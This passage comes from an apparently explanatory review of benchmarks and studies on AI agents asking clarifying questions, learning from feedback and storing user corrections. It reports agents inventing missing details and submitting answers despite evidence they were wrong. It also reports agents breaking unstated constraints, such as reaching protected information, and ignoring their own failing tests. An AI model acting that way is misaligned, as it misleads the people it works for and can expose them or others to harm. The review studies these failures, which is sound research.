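Researchers score the questions by *recall*, the share of the gaps that the agent asked about, and *precision*, the share of its questions that addressed a gap. Some combine the two into one score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so its combined score is under 15%.

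### Missing information, impossible requests and confirmations

An agent may need to consult the user even when the request is clear. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi et al., 2026) uses simulated versions of nine everyday apps, such as Amazon and Spotify, and distinguishes three situations in which the agent should consult the user. *Missing information* means that several actions fit the request, as when the user wants to attach a workout note and there are two. An *impossible request* can't be carried out as stated, such as a request to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist. A *confirmation* is needed when the agent could go ahead but the user would want to approve the step first. In one task, for example, the user's brother has sent money for some shopping, but the amount doesn't match the total price.

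In the sales report, these might be a choice between two ledgers, a September ledger that finance hasn't closed yet, and an address list that includes two outside companies.

The simulated user has a short list of questions and answers. If the agent's question matches one on the list, the user gives the answer in natural wording. Otherwise, the user replies with something like "Please decide it yourself". An agent passes only if its work is correct and it has asked every necessary question.

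The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, passed 50% of the tasks with missing information, 62% of those with impossible requests and 61% of those that needed confirmation. It passed 36% of the tasks that combined two or three of these. Missing information was also hardest for Qwen 3.7 Max, which passed 33% of those tasks and 68% of the confirmation tasks. A likely reason is that impossible requests often produce an error message, and some requests in the confirmation tasks state when to check with the user. When information is missing, an agent can proceed without asking, for example by attaching one of two workout notes it finds.

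With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 13% of the tasks when the user refused to tell it anything and 78% when the agent had all the answers from the start. When it had to ask for them, it passed 42%, but a task counted as passed only if the agent had also asked every necessary question.

Agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions on the tasks they failed. Some never noticed a problem, and others noticed it but made up the missing detail. Some agents failed even after getting a good answer, because they forgot an earlier requirement or mixed up the answers to several questions they had asked together.

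### Do agents notice that something is missing?

An agent that never asks questions may be unable to use the answers, or it may not realise that it needs any. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests these two possibilities separately. A model cut each of 500 detailed reports of software faults down to a vague summary. Agents then tried to fix the faults with the full report, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user whom they were required to question.

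All six models fixed significantly more faults when they questioned the user than when they had only the summary, but fewer than when they had the full report. The better models could use answers well. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

The agents were much worse at deciding when to ask. In a second experiment, they received either a full report or a summary, and asking was optional. When the prompt said only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the summaries. When the prompt said that questions were critical to success, this fell to 18%, and it asked unnecessary questions for only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder asked nothing under any of the prompts. Llama 3.1 barely distinguished between summaries and full reports. With the strongest prompt,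 it asked questions for 94% of the summaries and 93% of the full reports.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers counted only questions in the first three turns. On the other hand, the gaps in these summaries were unusually obvious. Real reports that lack information tend to include more code and error messages, which makes them look more complete.

#### Gaps that appear during the work

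An agent can't see some gaps in its instructions until it has started the task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks with three to five such gaps each. In one, the user asks about "overcrowded" schools, but the database doesn't define the word. People checked that the missing information could not be guessed or found by searching, and the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking.

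The table counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model and type of task | Solved with all the information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
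| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

The low success rates are partly due to the rule that an agent must resolve every gap, which means an agent can ask about most of what it needs and still usually fail. For example, an agent with an independent 60% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four in 13% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would do so at least once 34% of the time, which is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

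Newer models did better, so these scores may soon be out of date. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the programming tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, and asked questions about 55% of the gaps in them.

Agents didn't always ask a question when they noticed a problem. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 failures on database tasks in which Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong objective or made up information, even though it could have asked. In 8 of them, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. The GPT models more often formed a wrong belief early and worked confidently from it.

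### Omissions that stop the work and omissions that don't

The consequences of not asking depend on what the request leaves out. Huang and colleagues tested this with 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six incomplete ones in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, and a run that stopped to wait for an answer usually counted as unfinished.

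| Version of the request | Work completed | Constraints respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Unclear goals and context mostly prevented agents from completing the work. When the constraints were left out, agents finished just as often, but every completed run broke a rule. The test's design partly explains this, since agents can hardly be expected to obey rules they haven't seen, and the tasks include tools that reach protected information. But the agents could have asked before using those tools.

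The agents rarely asked questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average success rate on the complete request. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraint was missing. The smaller gain implies that agents asked in only about 4% of the runs with a missing constraint, if the tasks they asked about were of average difficulty. The estimated gains are probably too high, because the method assumes that a single question would recover everything the request lacked.

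This silence is dangerous because the user has no reason to look for a problem. An agent that doesn't know which product to report on will probably stop or hand over something obviously wrong. If it doesn't know about the distributors, it delivers a correct report to the wrong people, and the manager sees only that the report went out on time. The manager should therefore write down prohibitions first and let the agent ask about the layout.

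The harness also affected how often agents asked. Across the incomplete versions, agents asked in about 27% of runs in one harness and 9% to 11% in the other three. A developer can therefore change how often a model asks without retraining it.

### Remembering instead of asking

An agent that has worked for the manager before may not need to ask. *π-Bench* simulates five people, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, who each give an agent 20 tasks in a row. Some requirements carry over from earlier sessions, such as a file-naming convention the user settled on. The proactivity score is the share of unstated requirements that the agent meets unprompted or asks about before the user has to supply them. GPT-5.4 had the highest average of nine models, at 67%.

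To test whether the history helped, the researchers removed earlier sessions from tasks that depended on them. Proactivity fell by 9.5 percentage points on average, and by almost 14 for GPT-5.4. The quality of the finished work fell by only 2.5 points, because the simulated user eventually supplied whatever the agent had missed. Losing the history therefore mainly affected the user, who had to repeat information.

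But the proactivity score gives equal credit for remembering a requirement and for asking about it, so an agent that asks about the naming convention every month scores as well as one that remembers it, although the manager would notice the difference. The 9.5-point drop shows that agents left many requirements for the user to raise, even with a record of past work. It doesn't measure how many questions the earlier sessions made unnecessary.

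### When to ask

An answer is worth less once the agent has built on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures how quickly the value falls. Whether or not the agent had asked, the researchers inserted a message with the missing information partway through the task, beginning with something like "By the way, I should have mentioned". They timed it as a share of the number of steps the agent needed when it had the full request. On one set of short tasks, agents solved this share at least once in three attempts:

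| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input data |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal had to arrive almost immediately. These tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so 10% is the first or second step. Information about the input data was less valuable at first but lost its value more slowly, perhaps because agents could find some of it themselves.

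The paper's abstract overstates both patterns. It claims that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the work, but about a quarter of the benefit remained at 30%. It also claims that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. That was true of clarifying the input data at 90%, but agents given a missing goal that late did about as well as agents who never got it. Information about constraints still helped at 90% on a set of programming tasks, where agents succeeded 68% of the time with it and 56% without it. Some of these comparisons are based on only a handful of tasks.

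When models decided for themselves whether to ask questions, they asked late or not at all. Each model was tested in 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of them, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Agents shouldn't necessarily ask everything before they start, because they have to look around to know what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description, without access to the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps rather than 61%. For the sales report, reading the ledger and the address list does no harm, so an agent could sensibly read both, ask about the returns and the distributors, and only then start adding up. It could ask about the file name at any time before saving.

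### Training models to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, to ask better questions, using reinforcement learning on 120 tasks of each type. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it earned up to one more point, in proportion to how many of the gaps it had found, but nothing for solving the task.

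Recall, precision and the share of tasks solved all rose on 30 new tasks of each type. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in programming tasks, and one trained only on programming tasks asked better questions in database tasks. This suggests that the model learned something general about when it lacked information. But with 30 tasks of each type, a single task changes the share solved by more than three percentage points, and the new tasks had the same kinds of missing information and the same simulated user as the training tasks.

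The points also determine how likely a question must be to find a gap before it is worth asking. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a miss loses 0.1. Asking is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of hitting a gap exceeds 0.1/(0.55 + 0.1), or about 15%. A model trained this way would gain from asking six questions to find one gap. That may be right for an agent about to email profit margins to a list of strangers, but it would be maddening in an agent choosing a font. A developer could raise the penalty or, following the formula for when a question is worth asking, make it depend on the stakes.

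### Questions take up people's time

In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per task and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6, and many of them were off target. The tests mostly don't count the time a real user would spend answering. Chen and colleagues leave precision out of their main score to avoid penalising reasonable questions they hadn't foreseen. Trinh and colleagues penalise irrelevant questions but not relevant ones, even if a question interrupts a client call.

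Agents can reduce the burden on users by looking things up first. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code and then asked about what it couldn't find there. It obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder with a third fewer questions. DeepSeek-V2 asked questions immediately, often about technical details that the person reporting the bug wouldn't know.

The 2023 study is somewhat reassuring because people found answering questions easier than writing. But those participants were paid to use a chatbot, and a manager with a deadline may be less willing to answer five questions.

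### Simulated users are too helpful

The simulated user in these tests reads each question carefully and gives the right answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real people. Chen and colleagues checked 312 replies by hand and judged only four to be wrong. This shows that the simulated user follows its script, but a real manager might skim the question or answer "yes" to an either-or question.

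Simulated users can also be stricter than people. The one in *HiL-Bench* responds "irrelevant question" to anything too broad. A real manager asked "Is there anything I should know about the recipients?" might well remember the distributors, but an agent would get nothing for asking this simulated user the same question.

The more serious limitation is that researchers created each gap by removing a requirement from a complete task, so somebody had already put that requirement into words. *HiL-Bench* also requires every gap to have one exact answer. The tests therefore model forgotten requirements reasonably well, but not tacit, unknown or unformed ones. They may also exaggerate how often agents need to ask, because real projects often contain answers that the agent could find for itself, and *HiL-Bench* rules these out.

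Li and colleagues also tried using GPT-4, playing invented people, in place of their human participants. It imitated human answers well on the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not on the moral question about stealing bread. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for testing a question about file formats, but misleading for testing one about whether a customer's complaint is serious enough to mention in a report.

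### What a trial with real users would add

A trial could recruit people who already do a recurring task and randomly assign them to an agent that may ask questions or one that may not. A third group should spend as long writing a longer request as the first group spends answering questions, since otherwise any benefit might come from the extra attention people give to the task. Participants would judge the results against their own requirements, including ones they noticed only later.

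Such a trial could measure how long people take to answer and return to their other work, how often their answers are wrong, and whether a question reminds them of something the agent didn't ask about. Such reminders could make questions more valuable than the tests suggest, because a simulated user with a fixed list of answers can't be reminded of anything. The trial should also run for several months, because managers who tire of the questions may start approving whatever the agent suggests. These approvals could be worse than no answer, since the agent would treat the matter as settled.

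## How feedback and corrections build up a specification

A manager reading a finished report can object to things that neither the request nor the agent's questions mentioned. Each objection adds to the specification. But reading the report can also change what the manager wants, so the specification may change while the agent is trying to meet it.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine people who build software on language models. The participants had up to 40 minutes to create automatic checks for GPT-3.5 Turbo's output. The model had listed up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, with a sentence about each one and no hashtags. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which the participants could edit. The participants then graded outputs as good or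 bad while EvalGen wrote several versions of each check and kept the one that best matched their grades.

Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered some of their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, had required every item on the list to be a proper noun, but after seeing more of the model's lists, they wanted this only of most items. Another hadn't considered whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

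Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and found this useful, but people who started this way still refined their criteria later. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. Some scores were low mainly because people were still unsure of their own criteria.

If some of a user's criteria depend on what the model produces, the user can't write them down before seeing any output. The criteria may also change when a developer switches to a new model, because the new model will make different mistakes.

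Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging outputs, but a study of nine people in short sessions can't establish that. Most of the nine worked on a task the researchers supplied, whereas the sales manager has judged monthly reports for years. The researchers doubt that more time would settle people's criteria, and they compare people to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. The comparison fits exceptions best. For example, a manager may have a firm rule on returns but no view on how to treat an order that a customer returned and then bought again until one appears in the ledger.

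The later criteria may not have been better, either. Someone who relaxes "all proper nouns" to "most" may have realised that the rule was too strict, or may have got used to poor work. One participant twice graded an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. An agent that learned from those grades would wrongly treat them as the participant's opinion of the output.

### A user who learns from consequences

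In the payment example from Liu and colleagues, the user asks for a module that retries timed-out payments, without knowing that most of those payments have already gone through. Their benchmark, TiGanEval, contains 64 tasks with a gap of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. The researchers fixed five requirements for each task beforehand. The opening instruction covers none of them in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can discover all the remaining requirements by reading the project's files and records or by running experiments.

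The payment task would proceed like this:

1. The user asks for the retry module.
2. The agent works on the project and submits a result. It can ask questions, but the user answers only from what they know so far, and otherwise tells the agent to find out from the project.
3. Hidden tests check all five requirements. Neither the user nor the agent sees the scores.
4. If the work fails, the user encounters one consequence, such as an order charged twice, and writes a new instruction.
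5. The agent tries again, up to a total of four submissions.

An agent can avoid these rounds by reading the payment records before it writes the module. It would find that the timed-out order had already been charged, and would complete the order without charging for it again.

For comparison, each model also attempted the tasks with an instruction that stated all five requirements, and had one submission. The table gives the share of tasks in which the eight frontier models met every requirement:

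| Model | Full instruction | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, fourth submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8% | 4.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9% | 3.1% | 23.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
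| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |

The partial instruction lowered success on the first submission by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 41 of the 64 tasks with the full instruction but only 7 with the partial one. Feedback raised that number to 19, recovering about a third of the loss. Kimi-K3 recovered about 70% of its loss.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes the drop look steeper. On its first submission, GPT-5.6-Sol met 49% of the individual requirements, compared with 89% when it had the full instruction. Partial success would matter to a user who could accept one mistake, but it wouldn't help the sales manager if that mistake was emailing the distributors.

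These agents were prompted to treat the user's messages as evidence that could be wrong about causes. In a separate run, agents were prompted to carry out the instructions literally, and the share of requirements they met on the first submission was 16 to 34 percentage points lower. The literal prompt also forbade them to infer further requirements from the project's records, so an ordinary prompt would probably give results in between. Still, a manager could easily add a sentence such as "Check the ledger and past reports for anything I've left out".

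The partial instruction lowered results more on research tasks than on software tasks. With it, the models' first submissions met 56% to 81% as many requirements as with the full instruction on software tasks, but only 30% to 66% as many on research tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 8 of the 24 research tasks with the full instruction and none with the partial one, even after four submissions. An agent can often discover a missing software requirement by running the program, but it mostly has to find research requirements by reading the records. The same is true of the sales report, because including returns doesn't cause an error message.

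TiGanEval covers unknown requirements, which exist before the work starts, but not unformed ones. *DiscoverLLM*, which Liu and colleagues compare with their benchmark, simulates a user whose intentions develop during the conversation, so an agent can't find them by reading the project's files.

### Why feedback closed only part of the gap

The simulated user reports a consequence, and the agent has to work out the rule behind it. In one task, the user complains that a program didn't release a connection after a response ended, which could eventually use up all the connections. Under the full rule, the program must close each response exactly once, whether reading finishes, fails or stops halfway, and must not read a response after closing it. An agent that fixes only the reported case leaves the others broken. Similarly, if the manager writes "the Henderson order came back, so the northern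 total is wrong", an agent could delete that order and leave the other 39 returns in the report.

The frontier models met 45% of the reported requirements at the next submission and another 15% at the one after that. They missed the remaining 40% both times. Most of these missed requirements weren't too difficult for the models, because they met 84% of them when the full instruction stated the rule. After the first submission, no model met more than 18% of its remaining unstated requirements before the user reported a problem with them.

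Liu and colleagues describe repairing only the reported case as the most common failure, but their own audit of 100 failed runs doesn't support this. These were the main causes:

| What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent used a rule of its own instead of the project's | 25% |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call | 24% |
| The agent's own test showed the problem, but it didn't fix it | 21% |
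| The agent repaired the reported case but not the rule | 11% |
| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief, despite contrary records | 10% |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5% |
| A repair broke a requirement that the agent had already met | 4% |

Agents therefore more often disregarded evidence they already had than drew too narrow a lesson from a complaint. (The audit included four small open models, which caused 14 of the 24 breakdowns.)

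The test's design also limits how much feedback can help. The user reports one problem after each failed submission, so the agent hears about at most three before its fourth and last attempt. In 89% of the tasks, the opening instruction leaves out four or five requirements. An agent that fixed every reported problem but inferred nothing else would still fail those tasks. A real manager could list several faults at once and allow more attempts, but could also miss a fault, while the simulated user always encounters a consequence of one.

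One task shows the difference between fixing the fault a user reports and finding the rule behind it. The agent had to build a nightly check that recorded any service whose settings had changed. After the first submission, the user complained that the same problem had several open records. GPT-5.6-Luna went back to the project's definitions and changed how its program identified a record. This change also met a requirement the user never mentioned, about when a record closes and when a new one opens. GPT-5.6-Luna had met all five requirements by its fourth submission. GPT-5.6-Sol fixed the reported fault, received a second complaint about the same requirement, and then resubmitted its work unchanged twice.

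#### Planning before the work

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent investigates the project and writes a plan before it changes anything. Liu and colleagues tested plan mode on three of the models, with one submission each. The share of tasks completed stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna, fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3, and fell from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

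Nobody reviewed these plans, though. In *SWE-chat*, real users often interrupted when they saw a plan. A sales manager who read "email the report to the Sales list" might likewise remember the distributors. TiGanEval can't test whether seeing a plan helps users notice missing requirements, because its users don't know those requirements either.

### Keeping corrections for later tasks

If the manager takes the returns out of September's report, the agent writing October's report should leave them out without being told. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) proposed an early method for this. People who use a writing assistant edit its drafts anyway, so the method infers the preference behind the edits and uses it when writing the next draft. It did better than the alternatives on two tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user, and the researchers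 left tests with people to future work.

Corrections are hard to reuse because they often don't state the rule the agent should follow. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 331 corrections and clarifications from *SWE-chat*. In 178 of them, the user pointed out a problem, but about three quarters of the time didn't say what they wanted instead.

Their system, LiveAsset, therefore interprets each correction together with the work before and after it. For the sales report, it would work roughly like this:

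1. The manager writes "the north looks too high", and the agent's revision drops 40 returned orders. LiveAsset compares the two versions to infer what the complaint meant.
2. It saves an entry with three parts: an explanation of what the manager expects and why, a list of requirements that it can check, and any facts the manager supplied.
3. When another correction arrives, it adds to the entry or revises it. It keeps earlier requirements that the new correction doesn't contradict.
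4. It groups related entries under a description of the situation, such as "monthly reports for regional managers". When a new request matches the description, the agent receives all the entries in that group.
5. Before the agent's reply reaches the manager, a checker marks each requirement as met, unmet or not applicable. If any is unmet, the agent revises its work. The revisions stop when nothing is unmet or when a new version doesn't meet more requirements than the last.

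The goal is for the agent's work y on a new request q to satisfy every learned expectation that applies. Formally, α_j(q, y) = 1 ⇒ β_j(q, y) = 1 for every expectation j, where α_j is 1 if the expectation applies to the request and the work, and β_j is 1 if the work satisfies it. The system can therefore fail by misjudging whether an expectation applies or whether the work satisfies it.

The checker examines the work after the agent's tool calls have taken effect, so it can correct a message to the manager but can't recall an email to the distributors. A rule about recipients therefore needs a separate check before the agent sends anything.

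#### How well the stored corrections worked

Simulated users first corrected an agent over several turns. The agent then either repeated the same request from the beginning or tried a related task, without further corrections. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Luna. The first three columns give the share of requirements from the earlier session that it met on repeating a task, and the last two give its score on related tasks, out of 100:

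| Information from earlier sessions | π-Bench | PERMA | Vita | PAST-Bench | SkillEvolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 13% | 23% | 64 | 82 |
| Complete record | 80% | 88% | 79% | 93 | 86 |
| Skill written from the record | 55% | 70% | 73% | 84 | 85 |
| Short memories (Mem0) | 61% | 85% | 69% | 90 | 83 |
| Automatically checked rules (TellOnce) | 74% | 88% | 73% | 75 | 81 |
| LiveAsset | 93% | 95% | 90% | 96 | 86 |

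Most of the improvement came from giving the agent the complete record of the earlier session. LiveAsset added 7 to 12 percentage points when the agent repeated a task, but much less on related tasks. With DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the complete record scored 96 on PAST-Bench, compared with 87 for LiveAsset. With both models, agents also completed more tasks using the complete record on PERMA, a test of shopping and travel advice. A manager with one recurring report could therefore get much of the benefit by giving the agent last month's conversation, at least until the record becomes too long.

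The skills did worse than the complete record in every column, so summarising the conversation seems to have lost details that mattered. A manager who turns a month of corrections into a skill should probably keep the original messages too.

Removing the explanations lowered the share of requirements the agent met on repeated tasks by 3 to 14 percentage points, even though the list of requirements stayed the same. Removing the final check and revision lowered it by 1 to 9 points. Removing the explanations did more harm in five of six comparisons. The entry for the sales report should therefore include the reason, "they mustn't see our margins", as well as the ban on emailing distributors.

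In a closer study of 20 π-Bench tasks, the agent fixed 18 of the 19 missing requirements that the checker identified. Most of the remaining failures were requirements that the checker had missed. In 10 of 78 runs, the work passed every internal check but still left a requirement unmet. On repeated tasks, LiveAsset also used about a third to a half more tokens than an agent with no stored corrections, not counting the tokens used to create the entries.

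These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated users checked each output against the same criteria that later determined the scores and based their corrections on them. The tests therefore measure whether a system retains and applies careful feedback, and a busy manager would give less of that than the simulated users did.

### Correcting an agent while it works

The manager could also correct the agent before it builds the rest of the report on a mistake. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) first gave eight people a prototype for Microsoft Excel that paused after each step. All eight found it useful to correct a single step, but five hesitated because they couldn't predict what the edit would change later. Three had trouble turning their goals into instructions at the start, and all eight wanted help deciding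 what to question.

The researchers then built PISTA, an Excel agent with features for each of these problems. Before it starts, it lists decisions that the user may want to make, such as how to treat missing values. It pauses whenever it has changed data or formulas, or made a choice that affects later steps. Each time, it shows the formula it used, so the user can check one formula instead of hundreds of cells and then correct the step. If later steps depend on the corrected one, PISTA redoes them in a separate branch and keeps the original for comparison. The sales manager could switch from order date to invoice date this way and compare the totals.

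Sixteen people each did two five-part tasks, one with PISTA and one with a version that had none of these features. On average, they completed 53% of the parts with PISTA and 50% without it. They noticed 2.1 problems per session with PISTA and 1.8 without it, but the researchers report no significance test for that difference.

PISTA had clearer effects on how people worked. Their prompts averaged 13 words instead of 28, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again. They also sent fewer prompts, averaging 4.00 with the plain version and either 3.18 or 2.19 with PISTA (the paper contains both figures). Afterwards, they explained in more detail what the agent had done (p = 0.015), and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result.

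Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people caught errors they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet. Several participants said so in interviews, but the completion rates don't show an advantage. The researchers also supplied the tasks, which they adapted from questions on Excel forums, so the study couldn't test whether pausing reminds people of their own requirements. Pausing might well remind the sales manager, who would see the address list before the email went out.

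Participants trusted PISTA more than the plain version, and one said this trust made them feel less need to check thoroughly. The completion rates were 53% and 50%, so participants had little reason to check PISTA's work less.

### How stored corrections go wrong

#### Rules that are too general

Suppose the manager removes a regional manager from October's email because she is on leave. An agent that saves this as a rule will leave her out in November too. The manager's words can also fit more than one rule. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, all nine participants had a criterion against hashtags. One wanted the model not to list Nike if the tweet said "#Nike", while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check that looked for the "#" character, which suited only the second person. More grades wouldn't have helped the first person, because every version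 of the check contained the same misreading.

A system can also generalise too little. In three of the simulated histories, TellOnce, which turns corrections into rules, treated every instruction as specific to one task and stored nothing.

It helps to save the purpose of a correction. In one LiveAsset run, the agent had to share a note and chose the recipients by the rule it had learned instead of copying names from earlier notes. For the sales report, "the current regional managers, and nobody outside the company" will stay correct longer than a list of four addresses.

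#### Outdated preferences

Saving a correction doesn't remove the information it replaces. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a memory system that retrieved an outdated record even though it had stored the correction. In a successful LiveAsset run, by contrast, the entry stated that an old label was no longer in use, and the checker confirmed that the agent hadn't used the label.

Somebody still has to report the change. If the finance department introduces a new code for returns, the old rule will still look valid to the agent, which will follow it until a person notices the wrong total. Preferences can also fade without any outside event, as they did in the experiments by Simon et al., so an agent could confirm a new preference the next month before making it permanent.

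#### Conflicting corrections

In September the manager asks for a one-page report, and in October she asks for a line for every product. These requirements conflict only in months when the products don't fit on one page, so the agent may store both without noticing the conflict. Following the newest correction is simple, but it gives the wrong result if the October request was an exception.

Conflicts are more likely when several people correct the same agent. For grading, Shankar and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote or adjusting for each person's accuracy. Neither works well for a sales report, because three regional managers who want the distributors included shouldn't outvote the person responsible for the margins. The agent would need to record who made each correction and ask that person before overriding it.

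#### Approvals without checks

Agents can also learn from a manager's approval, but how much they learn depends on whether the manager checked the work. Suppose the stored rule on partial returns has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a manager who checks would notice the error half the time. One approval from that manager lowers the chance to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11%, and three independent approvals lower it to about 3%. If the manager approves the reports without reading them, the chance remains 20%.

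An agent that can't tell careful approvals from careless ones would become confident in a rule that nobody had examined, and would have less reason to ask about it. Even careful approvals are rarely independent, because a manager who can't see an error in September's total will probably miss the same kind of error in October for the same reason.

The simulated users in TiGanEval and LiveAsset don't approve work this way, so neither test shows how often it would happen. An agent could reduce the risk by asking about a specific decision: "I left out 12 partial returns worth $3,400. Is that right?" The manager can still say yes without looking, but the agent has at least brought up the rule. The agent shouldn't treat the answer as approval of the recipients or the invoice dates.
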